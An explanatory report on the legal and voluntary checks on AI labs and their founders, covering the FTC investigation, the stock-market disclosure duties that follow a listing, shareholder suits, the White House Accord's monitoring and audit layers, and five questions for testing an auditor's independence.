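The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, doesn't have to wait for someone with a right to sue. Its investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies became public on 30 September 2026, a day after leading labs had promised at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

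On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which require a company to hand over evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It also planned to ask METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). With that information, the FTC would not have to depend on the labs' own accounts. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. The agency could therefore see test results that a founder had kept from the directors.

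The FTC has less power over what a lab does next. It enforces a law against unfair or deceptive practices. If a founder waived the tests on a model and the lab then advertised it as fully tested, the FTC could have a strong case. It would have a harder case if the lab had released the same model with a frank warning. A first breach of the general ban usually leads to an order about future conduct, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order.

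An order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bind an executive personally, which matters in AI because people who leave one lab often start another. In 2023 the FTC completed an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly after a data breach. It required the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he might lead in future. A similar order against an AI founder could require safety tests and would still apply if the founder resigned.

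States have their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The FTC is independent of the founders but much less independent of the president. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, and the administration has quarrelled openly with Amodei. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) said that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this, although people at other AI companies had received demands too. The inquiry may be justified whatever officials think of Amodei. But employees who already trust him can easily see him as the victim, as RZIM's directors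 saw Zacharias.

### Once a lab sells shares to the public

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it took on duties that OpenAI doesn't yet have. A listed US company must publish audited accounts every year and report its results every quarter. It has four business days to announce certain events, such as a chief executive's departure, and it must disclose significant deals with its executives. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The delay may be wise, but it also postpones OpenAI's duty to give investors a full account of its business with companies Altman partly owns.

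The rules exist to protect investors, who don't always need to know the same things as the public. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning doesn't describe the risks of any particular model, and it helps the company in court, because investors who bought shares after it was published can hardly claim they weren't warned. Anthropic was more specific about the FTC inquiry, which it said could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A founder has little choice but to disclose an inquiry once it matters to investors.

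Shareholders can sue a company that misled them if they lost money when the truth came out. Such suits do little to restrain a founder whose risky release sends the share price up. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee a vital risk. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let such a case proceed in 2021 because the shareholders had argued convincingly enough that Boeing's board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety. More than two and a half years after the second crash, the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Directors of a listed AI lab who never discuss test results run a similar risk of being sued.

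Delaware also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue to make directors balance profit against the company's stated purpose. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a $2 trillion valuation, 2 per cent of Anthropic would cost $40 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offering price. The listing has therefore given many more people the right to sue this way, and the founders can't use their 50.1 per cent of the general vote to block a suit.

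A lawsuit over a balancing decision would be difficult to win, because judges uphold the decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and chose something that some person of sound judgement would have approved. Investors also have little reason to demand more caution if it would lower the value of their shares. By early December, Anthropic had been listed for barely two weeks, too short a time to show how much its new shareholders will restrain it.

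### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg signed for their companies, and Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A lab should monitor its models during training and after release, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the lab fixes any problems.

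The board committee is the most useful part of the Accord for restraining a founder, because it lets the auditor reach directors without going through the chief executive. But the Accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start".

The companies set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,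 points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who does not start examining it until the summer.

Access is a bigger problem than timing. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Less than three weeks later, Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues were dismissed, and the dismissals are disputed. Korbak was a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Koch argues that a voluntary system lets any lab share only what it likes. Even an auditor with generous formal access won't learn much if employees are afraid to answer its questions.

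Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force. If a lab falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, and investors in a listed lab might sue. This only works if the statement is specific, so officials should ask each lab to publish who the auditor is, what it will examine and when it will report. A law would be firmer, and after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI itself urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls.

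### Comparing the checks

| Check | Who can start it | Speed | Access to facts | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Its members | Can act before a release | Its chair gets the commercial board's papers | Can halt a release |
| State attorneys general, under the 2025 conditions | Officials in California and Delaware | Months, if they go to court | Mostly what OpenAI tells them | A court can order OpenAI to keep its commitments |
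| Private lawsuit | Someone with a legal right to sue, in time | About two years in Musk's case | Documents and sworn testimony | Damages or court orders, but only for a winner |
| FTC | The agency itself | Months to gather evidence, perhaps years to reach an order | Documents and testimony, through a court if necessary | Orders on future conduct, and fines for breaking them |
| Stock-market disclosure | Automatic once a lab lists | Days for some events, otherwise quarterly | Whatever matters to investors | The SEC can punish false statements |
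| Shareholder suit | Investors | Years | Documents and testimony if the case survives early challenges | Damages, which insurers often pay |
| White House Accord | The labs themselves | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | Whatever the lab shows its auditor | None |

Only OpenAI's safety committee is both quick and able to stop a release, and it consists of OpenAI's own nonprofit directors. An official who learned that another lab was about to release a dangerous model next week would have to persuade the lab or find a judge willing to issue an emergency order. Most of the other checks work by making founders expect to answer for a decision later, which is a weaker restraint on someone who believes the next two years will decide humanity's future. Protected whistleblowers can speed up any of these checks by telling officials which documents to ask for.

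### Testing an auditor's independence

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for more than a century, and the arrangement has sometimes gone wrong. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. US law now requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, to hire a listed company's financial auditor, and the company must tell the public if the auditor resigns. The Accord allows AI labs to make weaker arrangements, so a director or official should ask five questions about any auditor a lab hires.

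1. **Who can dismiss it?** Directors who owe nothing to the founder should choose the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to renew its contract.
2. **Could it afford to lose the lab as a client?** An auditor that earns 40 per cent of its income from one lab can't easily upset it. Donations from the founders count as income, and so do shares in the lab.
3. **Can it choose what to examine?** It should be able to see raw test results, including those for unreleased models, and question employees without a manager present.
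4. **Who reads its report first?** The directors should receive it no later than the founder does, before anyone at the lab can edit it.
5. **What can it say if it leaves?** Its contract should let it announce that it has resigned and whether the lab restricted its work, without revealing technical secrets.

A bad answer to the third or fourth question matters most, because it lets the founder control what the directors learn. Auditors can also lack independence for reasons other than money. AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked together or hope to, so directors should ask which members of the audit team used to work for the founder and which have applied for a job at the lab.
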